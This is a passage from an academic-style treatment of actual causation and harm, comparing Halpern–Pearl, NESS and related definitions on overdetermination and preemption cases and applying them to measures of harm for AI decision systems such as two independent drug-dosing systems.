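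This resembles the lawyers' repair of applying the but-for test to both fires as a group, but it avoids the two objections to that repair. AC3 requires causes to be minimal, which removes the passer-by's sneeze from the group. If the first fire destroyed the house an hour before the second arrived, we can include variables for the arrivals in the model and hold fixed the fact that the second fire never reached a standing house. The first fire is then a cause by itself, and the second is not part of any cause.

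If there are seven units of pollution and any five are enough for the injury, the causes under the modified definition are groups of three units, because removing three leaves only four. Each unit belongs to 15 such groups and has 15 NESS witnesses, each made up of four other units. The counts match because the three units outside a witness, including the candidate, form a group whose removal prevents the injury.

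Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which Halpern describes, also depends on the size of the group. A cause has degree of responsibility 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Each fire has degree 1/2 and each polluter 1/3. The NESS test does not include such a measure, though one could count the actual conditions that a sufficient set leaves out.

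Lee and Bareinboim say that for binary variables, being a direct NESS cause is equivalent to making a difference against some background of actual values. The two fires are a counterexample. The only background variable is the second fire, whose actual value is 1, and given that value the first fire makes no difference. Yet the first fire is a direct NESS cause, as Lee and Bareinboim show in an appendix.

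Only one direction of the claim holds. If the outcome depends on a candidate when the other inputs have their actual values, then the candidate passes the NESS test, because all the inputs together are sufficient for the outcome and the others alone are not. The converse fails because the sufficient set can omit some variables, and the outcome may depend on the candidate only when those variables take values they didn't actually have. In this respect the NESS test is closer to the original and updated HP definitions, although every condition in the sufficient set must actually hold.

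### Six versions of the loaded gun

Only the original definition counts loading the unfired gun as a cause, but this agreement among the others depends on the two gunmen acting independently. Suppose that the second gunman is the supervisor from the earlier example, who shoots exactly when the first gunman doesn't:

E = (C ∧ D) ∨ A, where A = ¬D

The gun is loaded (C = 1), the first gunman loses his nerve and doesn't shoot (D = 0), and the supervisor kills the prisoner (A = 1). The loading is not a NESS cause, because "C = 1 and D = 0" doesn't guarantee the death, and A = 1 guarantees it by itself. But Beckers points out that most definitions in the Halpern–Pearl style count the loading as a cause. If D is set to 1, the supervisor doesn't shoot, and the death depends on whether the gun was loaded. Part (b) also holds, even in its updated form, because the prisoner dies when the gun is loaded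 whether or not the first gunman fires it.

The modified definition gives nearly the same result. The prisoner would have lived if the gun had been unloaded and the first gunman had fired it, but neither change alone would have been enough. "The gun was loaded and the first gunman did not fire" is therefore a cause, and the loading is part of it.

The loading is also a cause under the productive definition. The tester may set D to 1, because loading the gun doesn't affect whether the gunman fires. With D set to 1, the prisoner lives if the gun is unloaded. Neither change alone saves the prisoner, so the minimality requirement holds. The asymmetry condition holds because loading an unloaded gun could not have saved the prisoner.

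Beckers gives six examples, including this one, that share the equation for E and the facts C = 1 and A = 1. The table shows whether loading the first gun is a cause of the death under each definition. The verdicts for the productive definition come from applying it to each model.

| How the gunmen are related | First gun fired? | Original | Updated | Modified | Productive | NESS and Beckers 2021 |
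|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes |
| First copies second (D = A) | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Second copies first (A = D) | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes |
| Independent | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| First holds back if second fires (D = ¬A) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second steps in if first doesn't fire (A = ¬D) | no | yes | yes | part | yes | no |

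Under the NESS test and the 2021 definition, loading the gun is a cause exactly when someone fired it. Beckers allows that the updated and modified verdicts might have a consistent rationale, but it's hard to see what it could be. In the last three rows, the bullet never left the gun. Why the first gunman didn't fire might matter for blame, but it can't make loading the gun a cause of the death.

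### The major and the sergeant

A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. The corporal obeys the major if the major gives an order, and otherwise obeys the sergeant. Let M be 1 if the major shouts "Charge", 0 if the major shouts "Halt" and −1 if the major is silent, and let S be 1 if the sergeant shouts "Charge". The corporal's action equals M unless M = −1, in which case it equals S.

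Most people say that only the major's order caused the charge. Under the original and updated definitions, the sergeant's order is also a cause, because the charge depends on it if the major is silent. Under the modified definition, it isn't even part of a cause, because changing the major's order to "Halt" is enough to stop the charge. The sergeant's order is not a NESS cause either, because any sufficient set containing it must also contain the major's order to charge (M = 1), which is sufficient alone.

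Lee and Bareinboim also do not count the sergeant's order as a cause, but their model (with a colonel) leaves the sergeant out of the soldiers' equation, so the soldiers would ignore the sergeant even if the colonel were silent. When the equation includes the sergeant, the productive definition still does not count the order as a cause, because setting M to 0 stops the charge without changing S.

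This verdict depends on packing everything the major might do into one variable. Suppose instead that H is 1 if the major shouts "Halt" and G is 1 if the major shouts "Charge":

Charge = ¬H ∧ (G ∨ S)

The corporal behaves as before, but "the major did not shout 'Halt'" is now a separate fact, and together with the sergeant's order it is sufficient for the charge. The sergeant's order becomes a NESS cause and a cause under the 2021 and productive definitions. Under the modified definition, it is part of a cause that also includes the major's order. The same question arose about whether "at least half a dose" may go on the list when someone gave a whole dose. Neither model is obviously wrong, so this example is weak evidence for or against any of the definitions.

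### The obedient gang

Rosenberg and Glymour's example of the gang that shoots on its leader's orders, which Beckers quotes, is harder to explain away. With D for the leader, X for one follower and Y for the death, the equations are:

Y = X ∨ D, where X = D

The follower's shot is a NESS cause, but under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition only the leader is a cause. Changing the follower's shot, X, wouldn't save the victim by itself. If D were 0, nobody would shoot and the victim would live, so D = 1 is a cause by itself, and the minimality condition AC3 rules out a larger cause that combines it with the follower's shot.

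The productive definition's minimality requirement also excludes the follower, even though the follower shot the victim, because setting D to 0 as the witness saves the victim without any separate change to X. Lee and Bareinboim introduced this requirement to keep a candidate from counting as a cause when the witness alone would change the outcome.

According to Rosenberg and Glymour, Halpern endorses the modified definition's verdict. They reply that responsibility implies causation unless someone offers a plausible principle that separates them, and that under that verdict a court would have to acquit followers who were sure to obey. Punishing the follower might be justified because joining a murderous attack is wrong whether or not one's own shot caused the death, but that doesn't explain why the leader's bullet caused the death and the follower's identical bullet didn't.

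A better defense is that the model is too coarse, because D stands for both the leader's order and the leader's shot. If the order is a separate variable that determines both shots, the case becomes a firing squad. The two shots together are then a modified cause, and the follower's shot is part of that cause. The follower's shot is also a cause under the productive definition. Adding a variable for whether the leader's bullet hits has the same effect. But these additions provide no new information about what the follower did, and the follower's shot is a cause under the NESS test and the 2021 definition with or without them.

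### A vote against the outcome

Beckers also relies on an example by Glymour and others for which, by Halpern's own account, the modified definition gives the wrong answer. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up (1) or stay at the campfire (0). If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person differs, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes on the round-up.

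Intuitively, only the first two votes caused the result. But under the modified definition, the third person's vote against the round-up is part of a cause, because the majority would have chosen the campfire if the second and third people had both switched their votes, while neither switch alone would have changed the result.

Beckers appears to be mistaken in saying that only the first two votes are causes under the 2021 definition. The list "the first person votes for, and the third, fourth and fifth vote against" is true and directly sufficient for the round-up. If the second person votes for, the first two agree and the round-up wins. If the second person votes against, the last four agree and the first differs, so the round-up wins again. Without the third person's vote, the list is not directly sufficient, because the second could vote against and the third for, and the campfire would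 win by three votes to two. The third person's vote against the round-up is therefore a direct NESS cause of the round-up. The 2021 definition counts every direct NESS cause as a cause, so it includes this vote too.

The idle battery counted as a cause of the light for the same reason. The list guarantees the result only through two different rules, one of which never applied. Halpern's remedy of adding variables to the model also works here. With a separate variable for whether each rule produced a win for the round-up, only the first two votes are causes under the modified definition, the NESS test and the 2021 definition.

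This removes one of Beckers's reasons for preferring the 2021 definition to the modified one. The obedient gang example and the consistent verdicts about the loaded gun still support his preference, and they seem strong enough on their own.

### Verdicts

The table applies each definition to the simplest model given for the case. "Part" means that the fact is only part of a cause.

| Candidate cause and outcome | Original HP | Updated HP | Modified HP | NESS | CNESS | Beckers 2021 | Productive |
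|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two fires, loss of the house | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One of seven units, injury | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy's throw, shattering | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw, shattering | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Trainee's shot, death | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Switch with two circuits, light | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
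| Boulder, hiker's survival | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Salts, ignition | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Loading the unfired gun, death (independent gunmen) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Loading the unfired gun, death (second gunman steps in) | yes | yes | part | no | no | no | yes |
| Sergeant's order, charge (one variable for the major) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
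| Follower's shot, death | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Third person's vote against, round-up | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes |

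## But-for definitions of harm when several causes each suffice

Tort law compensates people for harm, so courts must decide what counts as harm as well as who caused it. Under the most widely held definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This definition includes the but-for test. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states it in terms of possible worlds, where an event harms a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur. The account concerns overall harm, so a painful operation that saves someone's life is not a harm to them.

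The account works well in ordinary cases. According to Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, it explains why stabbing someone or keeping them from necessary medical care harms them. It also explains why death usually harms the person who dies, but may not harm someone who had only suffering ahead.

The but-for definition has more trouble with missed benefits. In an example by Ben Bradley that Hanna discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so by this definition the change of mind harmed Robin. Bradley objects that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. Hanna accepts that Robin was harmed but replies that the harm is small.

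### Counterfactual harm as a number

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a quantity that an AI system can use when it makes decisions. They start from a structural causal model, a measure U of how well off the person is, and a default action ā to compare the actual action with. If an agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

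h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. (For continuous outcomes, the sum becomes an integral.) Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off, weighted by how likely that outcome was, given everything that actually happened. The "max" replaces negative amounts with 0, because cases where the person would have been worse off go into a separate formula for benefit.

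Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, since half of the 40% unaffected by treatment 1 recover anyway. The default is no treatment, and U is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived without it.

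Each treatment raises the survival rate by 0.3, which is its expected benefit minus its expected harm (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second). A system that only maximizes survival therefore ranks them equally, but doctors generally prefer the first.

The user chooses the default action, which can settle the problem of missed benefits. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob golf clubs, the natural default is not giving them, so keeping them does no harm. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the natural default is handing them over, so keeping them harms him. This seems right, but the measure then relies on a prior judgment about what Alice owes Bob.

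### Two dosing systems

Suppose that two automated systems, A and B, independently order drugs for the same patient. Each orders a harmful dose, and either dose is enough to cause the whole harm. Let A and B be 1 for a harmful order and 0 for a safe one, and let Y be 1 if the patient suffers the harm. The equations are those of the two fires:

Y = A ∨ B, with U = 1 − Y.

| | A | B | Patient's utility |
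|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A ← 0, B ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is a safe order, system A's counterfactual harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0, because B's dose would have harmed the patient anyway. System B's counterfactual harm is 0 for the same reason. If we treat the two orders as one joint action, with two safe orders as the default, the harm is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

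Choosing a different default for A doesn't help, because the patient suffers the same harm whatever A orders. Making the effects uncertain helps only a little. If each dose has an independent 90% chance of causing the harm, A's expected harm is 0.09, the probability that A's dose takes effect and B's does not. B's is also 0.09, but the expected harm of the two orders together is 0.99.

Richens and colleagues designed their definition for one agent taking one action, and say it can be extended to several agents. An extension that computes a separate number for each agent in this way will have the same problem.

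### Blocking a path

Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Compared with not robbing him, Alice's robbery has a counterfactual harm of 0, because Bob would have lost the clubs to Eve. Richens and colleagues also give a path-specific version of their formula, which handles this kind of case, known as preemption.

The path-specific version applies the default action only along chosen paths. The user blocks the path from Alice's action to Eve's, so Eve's equation still uses Alice's actual robbery and Eve does nothing. The equation for Bob's clubs uses the default action, so Bob keeps the clubs in this counterfactual, and the harm is 1. The example of the trainee assassin and the supervisor has the same equations, so under this method, the trainee's shot also harmed the victim.

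In the dosing example, the harm is 0 whether the user keeps or blocks the direct path from A's order to the patient. This is the only path between them, since B's order does not depend on A's. If the user keeps it, B's dose harms the patient anyway. If the user blocks it, the default has no effect on the patient.

Even in cases of preemption, the measured harm depends on which paths the user blocks. Richens and colleagues compare two stories with the same equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. In both, the path-specific harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. They use the path-specific harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, arguing that Alice fired precisely because of the effect on Eve.

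This makes the choice of formula depend on Alice's motive. Hanna warns that people tend to call acts harmful when they think them wrong or badly motivated, and that this distorts their intuitions about harm. Richens and colleagues answer that "Did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, and that the two formulas measure different kinds of harm. That is reasonable, but a court deciding whether Alice harmed Bob would still have to choose between the formulas.

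### Harm done by a pair

Another repair keeps the but-for comparison but applies it to groups of events. Derek Parfit proposed this in 1984 for a case in which two people shoot him at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit says the two harm him together "because if both had acted differently, I would not have died". To exclude uninvolved people, such as Fred Astaire dancing nearby, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

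Neil Feit developed this into a theory of plural harm in 2015. A "plurality" is several events considered together, and some facts about harm hold only of pluralities. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) illustrate the idea in *Plural harm* with pearls that together form a circle, although no single pearl does. In the dosing example, the two orders together harm the patient, but neither does alone.

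This closely resembles the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, under which each fire is only part of a cause. The resemblance also holds for the seven units of pollution, where any three form a smallest group. But Feit allows harmful groups to combine into larger ones, so all seven units together also harm the victim. Jedenheim Edling points out the odd result that catching a finger in a door as a child and getting a parking ticket as an adult also combine into one harmful group.

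Jedenheim Edling's main objection uses a case from Alastair Norcross. Someone tricks Norcross into drinking slow poison. Its bitter taste sends him to a soda machine, where an assassin shoots him dead before the poison can act. Without the poisoning, he would not have gone to the machine and would have survived, so the poisoning and the shooting are not a smallest group. The shooting belongs to no other harmful group either, so on Feit's theory the assassin took no part in harming Norcross.

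We can give the dosing example the same structure by letting B copy A's order. If A had ordered a safe dose, B would have too, so A's counterfactual harm is now 1, while B's is still 0. B's order also no longer belongs to any harmful group, although B orders the same dose as before and that dose is still enough to harm the patient. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition excluded the obedient gang member for the same reason.

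Jedenheim Edling replaces the requirement that the group be as small as possible. A group of events now harms someone if:

- they would have been better off if none of the events had occurred;
- for each event in the group, they would not have been better off if that event had occurred without the others.

As under Feit's theory, groups that meet these conditions can combine into larger harmful groups. The poisoning and the shooting now qualify, since either would have killed Norcross without the other. The two orders also qualify when B copies A. Jedenheim Edling defends the second condition by saying that the shot was "clearly in some sense" sufficient to kill. The repair therefore adds a kind of sufficiency to a but-for account, which brings it closer to the tradition Wright works in.

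It has a problem when the contributions are unequal. Suppose that A's dose causes 100 units of pain with or without B's, while B's alone would cause 75. A's counterfactual harm is 25 units, B's is 0, and the pair's is 100. But the pair is not a harmful group under either principle, because the patient would have been better off if B had ordered the harmful dose and A had not. Versions that measure degrees of harm count the pair as a harmful group, because only stopping both orders prevents all 100 units. Feit adopts such a version. Jedenheim Edling considers one but is not convinced that it is needed.

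Carlson and colleagues argue that both theories contradict themselves. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. One would have cured the headache without side effects, but two also give him heartburn. He would have taken either pill without the other. His well-being is 0 with no pills, 10 with one and 8 with two. Each pill harms him, since he would have been at 10 without it. Harmful groups can combine into a larger harmful group, so the two pills together harm him. But he would have been at 0 without them, so by the matching definition of benefit they also benefit him. This is a contradiction, because nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

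The contradiction comes from the rule that lets harmful groups combine. Without it, each pill harms the man and the pair benefits him, which is odd but consistent, and the verdict on the dosing example doesn't change. But Carlson and colleagues doubt that any version of plural harm will succeed. They think that when two people shoot someone, the more intuitive judgment is that each shot harms the victim, and no theory of this kind can imply this.

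This matters more for assigning responsibility than the contradiction does. Jedenheim Edling notes that a group can harm someone even though each member's act benefits that person. For example, two people each press a button, and together the presses cause a victim pain. If only one had pressed, the pain would have been much worse, and if neither had, there would have been none. Given that the other pressed, each person's press reduced the pain. So plural harm gives the right total for the two dosing systems, but a system's membership in a harmful group doesn't show that the system itself did any harm.

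### Can any counterfactual account succeed?

In another of Norcross's cases, the backup is something the same person would have done. The basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher named Phil, but would have dismembered him if he had not been using anger management techniques. The choking therefore left Phil better off than he would otherwise have been. Richens and colleagues' default action handles this case easily, because the user can compare the choking with leaving Phil alone.

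Aaron Thieme has proposed similar repairs. Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, blames the account's failures on its use of one criterion for every act, and revises it to prioritize the alternatives relevant in the situation. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues that accounts of harm go wrong by holding fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. On this view, the fact that Knight would have chosen something worse would not excuse the choking.

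In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (*Synthese*), Thieme (2026) argues that no version of the counterfactual account deals adequately with these cases. Thieme thinks they show that harm depends on grounding, the relation between a fact and the more fundamental facts in virtue of which it holds. Most philosophers have instead treated them as counterexamples to be fixed one at a time. If Thieme is right, assessing pairs of events instead of single events cannot be enough, because the harm of a pair is still only a difference between what happened and what would have happened.

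Other philosophers put less weight on such cases. In another *Synthese* paper, announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh writes that counterfactual accounts remain dominant and that objections based on special cases have limited force. But overdetermination is fairly common. Courts see it in pollution cases, and Barry and Øverland argue in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* that individual emitters overdetermine many of the harms of climate change.

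### A vehicle trapped between two others

The same gap appears in a measure designed for automated vehicles and mobile robots. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one agent's movement reduces another's options. An agent's feasible action space contains all the accelerations that would not lead to a collision. Let V be the size of agent j's feasible space given what everyone actually does, and V′ its size if agent i had instead made the move that norms lead people to expect, such as keeping a constant speed. Agent i's responsibility for j's path is

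(V′ − V) / (V′ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. George and colleagues limit the result to values between −1 and 1. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so it scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot more room, and scores −0.1.

The expected move has the same role as the default action in counterfactual harm, and the formula fails in the same way. Suppose two vehicles accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third vehicle between them. The third cannot avoid a collision, so V = 0. If either accelerating vehicle had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the third, so V′ = 0 as well and each accelerating vehicle scores 0. The trapped vehicle also scores 0 on a related measure of responsibility for its own path, so none of the three counts as responsible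 under the metric.

The score can also change abruptly. Suppose a vehicle has 10 units of feasible space, and one neighbor blocks 2 of them. That neighbor scores about 0.2 if nobody else is nearby. If a second neighbor blocks 6 of the other 8 units, the first neighbor's score rises to about 0.5, and if the second blocks all 8, it rises to about 1. If the second neighbor blocks all 10 units, the first neighbor's score drops to 0, although it still blocks the same 2 units.

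George and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that their metric measures individual responsibility and that cases of overdetermination call for measures of group responsibility. Applying their formula to the two vehicles as a group gives nearly 1, since the third vehicle would have had some safe options if both had made the expected move. Like plural harm, this gives the right total but doesn't determine how to divide it among the members of the group.

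### What the comparison gets right

The but-for comparison does not attribute losses to an agent if they would have happened anyway, which is often what we want. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has $80 in the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage it. One option is a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that penalizes risk never makes this trade. If it penalizes risk enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return. In the dosing example, however, B's order is part of the background that A cannot change, just as the market is for Alice's assistant.

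The comparison is also useful for choosing actions in advance. Richens and colleagues propose that a system maximize U − λh, where λ is the weight given to harm. They apply this to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, and find that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

With two dosing systems, the result depends on what A knows. Suppose B orders a harmful dose for one patient in ten, and A can't tell which patient. A harmful order from A then has an expected harm of 0.9, so the penalty discourages it. If A can see that B has already ordered a harmful dose, A's own order has an expected harm of 0, so the penalty has no effect at any value of λ. An auditor may be unable to tell how A's internal model represents this risk. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents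 from Behaviour*, prove that an AI system's behavior alone does not reveal how harmful its decisions are according to its own model.

So the 0 for each dosing system correctly measures only what that system's choice could have changed with the other's order fixed. A hospital needs to know this, because it means that replacing only one system would not have protected the patient.

Some philosophers think the but-for question is the only one that matters morally. Barry and Øverland quote Frank Jackson's view that "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes". They test it on a case in which 51 people, including Tom, shovel garden waste into a lake, which floods Robinson's island and drowns him. The waste from the other 50 would have been enough to drown him, so on this view Tom did nothing wrong.

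Barry and Øverland raise a difficulty for this position, though they do not claim to refute it. If someone could still rescue Robinson by imposing a burden on the people with the shovels, it seems permissible to impose more on them than on an uninvolved bystander. Someone who thinks Tom did nothing wrong has to deny this or explain it another way.

They also describe a version in which Tom shovels his waste into the lake after Robinson has drowned. Tom's but-for contribution is 0 in both versions, but his waste could have helped flood the island only in the first. Counterfactual harm has the same limitation. If a third system had ordered a safe dose for the patient, its harm would be 0, the same as A's and B's. Under the NESS test, each harmful order is a cause and the safe order is not. Some definitions of harm start from a causal verdict and a contrast between outcomes.

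## Putting the NESS test into a definition of harm

Under the causal account of harm, an event harms someone if it causes a state that is harmful to them. This account needs a definition of causation and a way to tell which states are harmful. Philosophers have mostly argued about the second. On one version, a state is harmful if it is bad in itself, as pain and disability are, and on another, if the person would have been better off without it.

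Contrastive versions compare pairs of events and pairs of states. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) argues that judgments about harm depend on such contrasts. Sipping hemlock seems to have harmed Socrates if the alternative was sipping wine, but not if the alternative was guzzling hemlock. Under Northcott's definition, a person suffers harm if one event rather than another causes one state rather than another, and the actual state is worse. Northcott reads "causes" as counterfactual dependence, so preemption remains a problem.

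Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, keep the contrasts but replace the but-for test with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. They also add three things to the structural causal model: an outcome variable O, which covers everything about the result that matters to the person; a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1; and a default utility d, which represents a level of well-being. An outcome can be a harm only if its utility is below d.

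The causal clause says that X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if:

- X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- For some other variables W with actual values w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] O = o′, where o′ is different from o.
- No smaller part of X = x meets these conditions.

X = x then harms the person if, for some alternative x′:

- H1: U(o) < d.
- H2: for some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and U(o) < U(o′).

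It *strictly* harms the person if it also meets H3: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome of [X ← x′] with nothing held fixed.

H1 separates harming from failing to benefit. Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs meets H2, since Robin would otherwise have had them. But if the default is that Robin has no clubs, he is no worse off than the default, so the decision does not harm him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and the decision would harm him.

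H2 requires a better outcome because the default may be unattainable. Suppose an operation can give a dying patient only temporary relief, and the default is good health. A successful operation causes an outcome worse than the default, but it does no harm because the alternative is death.

H3 covers cases where the alternative would have been worse. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, too late for its driver, Bob, to take over. It steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob far less than a collision would have. If we hold fixed that the two cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. If we hold nothing fixed, he would have been worse off without the swerve, so it did not strictly harm him. But if the model includes the option of alerting Bob, and he could then have avoided both crashes, the swerve strictly harmed him.

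### The drone

A military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighboring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell which camp it has found. It considers only the refugees' expected utility, so it bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The refugees would have died either way, but Beckers and colleagues think the drone harmed them.

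They write out equations for a similar case, in which a fatal heart attack strikes Batman just before a cannonball hits him. For the drone, let B be 1 if it bombs the refugees and R be 1 if the rebels are ready to attack. BK and RK are 1 if the bombs or the rebels kill the refugees, and D is 1 if the refugees die:

- BK = B
- RK = R ∧ ¬BK
- D = BK ∨ RK

These equations have the same form as those for the two rocks. Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, with d = 1. Without the bombing, the rebels would have killed the refugees, so the but-for comparison gives a harm of 0. But RK was actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, the refugees survive under [B ← 0]. The bombing rather than its absence therefore caused death rather than survival. H1 and H3 also hold, so the bombing strictly harmed the refugees.

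The argument depends on an intuition about preemption, and Northcott warns that such intuitions are unstable. If a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before a burglar's thugs arrive to do the same, people say the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper. But if a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who falls ill from the free drink, people deny that returning the coupon harmed the new guest, because the receptionist had plenty of other coupons. Northcott says the two cases have the same structure and suggests that framing may explain the different judgments.

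It is also possible that people are noticing a real difference. The loan shark's attack produces the injury itself, while returning the coupon only changes which coupon the new guest uses, as a switch changes which circuit lights a lamp. But this difference doesn't solve the 2022 definition's problem. If the model has one variable for each source of coupons, its equations are the same as those for the switch with two circuits, and the switch is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The guest who returned the coupon would then have harmed the new guest.

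### Two sufficient doses

Beckers and colleagues do not work through a case like the two fires, and say only that when a cause consists of several facts, each fact is "part of a cause". Their definition of harm still applies to the two dosing systems, which have the same equation as the two fires. Neither harmful order alone is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but the two together are, so only the pair does harm, as in Feit's theory of plural harm.

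One repair is to let parts of causes satisfy H2, as Halpern's later suggestion would allow. Each order would then count as harming the patient. But some facts that had no effect would also count as harms, such as loading the unfired gun in the case where the second gunman steps in. The repair also fails if B copies A's order, because B's order, like the obedient gang member's shot, then isn't even part of a cause.

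### Replacing the causal clause

Beckers and colleagues say that most of their analysis applies "without change" to other definitions of causation. No published definition of harm appears to use the NESS test, though some work comes close. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* uses the test to identify which actions caused a harm. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* uses CNESS to define responsibility and notes that the 2022 account of harm could be combined with it. The definition below is constructed from these published parts.

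The NESS test has no contrasts, so simply putting it in place of H2 would lose the comparison with a better outcome. The successful operation would then harm the patient, because it is a NESS cause of an outcome below the default. One way to keep the comparison is to apply it to the last link in the chain. C = c harms a person if:

- N1: U(o) < d.
- N2: C = c is a NESS cause of O = o.
- N3: let L = l be the last fact in the chain before the outcome, and W = w its witness. For some other value l′ and some values r of the remaining variables, (M, u) ⊨ [L ← l′, W ← w, R ← r] O = o′, with U(o′) > U(o).

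If C = c is a direct cause, L is C. If there are only two outcomes and the worse one happened, N3 always holds. For the CNESS version, we replace "NESS cause" in N2 with "CNESS cause", as Beckers defines it.

Each harmful order is a NESS cause of the patient's injury, just as each fire was a NESS cause of the loss of the house. The injury is worse than the default, and the patient might have been well if A's order had been different and B's were left unspecified. So A's order harmed the patient, and by the same argument so did B's. CNESS gives the same verdict, because a safe order from A would not have contributed to the injury.

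| Candidate harm | 2022 definition | NESS version | CNESS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's harmful order, B's independent | only as a pair | yes | yes |
| B's harmful order, copied from A | no | yes | yes |
| A third system's safe order | no | no | no |
| Drone bombs the refugees | yes | yes | yes |
| Drone holds fire and the rebels kill the refugees | no | yes | no |
| Loading the unfired gun (second gunman steps in) | only as a pair | no | no |

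### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, assign an amount to each harm. If X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′, the harm relative to that contrast is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)).

The harm that X = x does is the largest value over all such contrasts, or 0 if there are none. Suppose a meal costs $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is a 20% tip. If Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 does no harm, even though the waiter would prefer $30.

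The formula works with the NESS version if o′ is the better outcome from N3. The tipping figures stay the same, because Alice is the only cause. In the dosing example, the 2022 definition gives 1 for the pair and 0 for each order, while the NESS and CNESS versions give 1 for each order.

The results are less satisfactory when the doses are unequal. Suppose again that A's dose causes 100 units of pain with or without B's, and B's alone would cause 75. Under the 2022 definition, A's order does 25 units of harm, B's does none, and the two together do 100. Under the NESS version, A's order does all 100 units and B's still does none, because B's dose is not a necessary element of any set sufficient for exactly 100 units. If the model had a separate variable for "at least 75 units of pain", B's dose would be a NESS cause of that. But Beckers and colleagues deliberately put the whole outcome into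 one variable, so the definition doesn't count B's contribution.

The change of clause also affects the two treatments that each save 80% of patients. With a cure as the default, Beckers and colleagues calculate an expected harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes the death of the 20% it fails to save, since it kills them before the disease can. After treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease. Treatment 1 counts as a cause of a patient's death only if treatment 2 would have saved that patient, which has a probability of 0.8, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

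Under the NESS version, the two treatments tie at 0.2. The choice of treatment 1, together with the facts about a patient who does not respond to it, is sufficient for death from the disease. Without that choice, those facts are not sufficient, because treatment 2 might have cured the patient. CNESS gives the same tie if the model has separate variables for death from the disease and death from the treatment, because even a patient whom treatment 2 would have killed would have died from the treatment rather than the disease.

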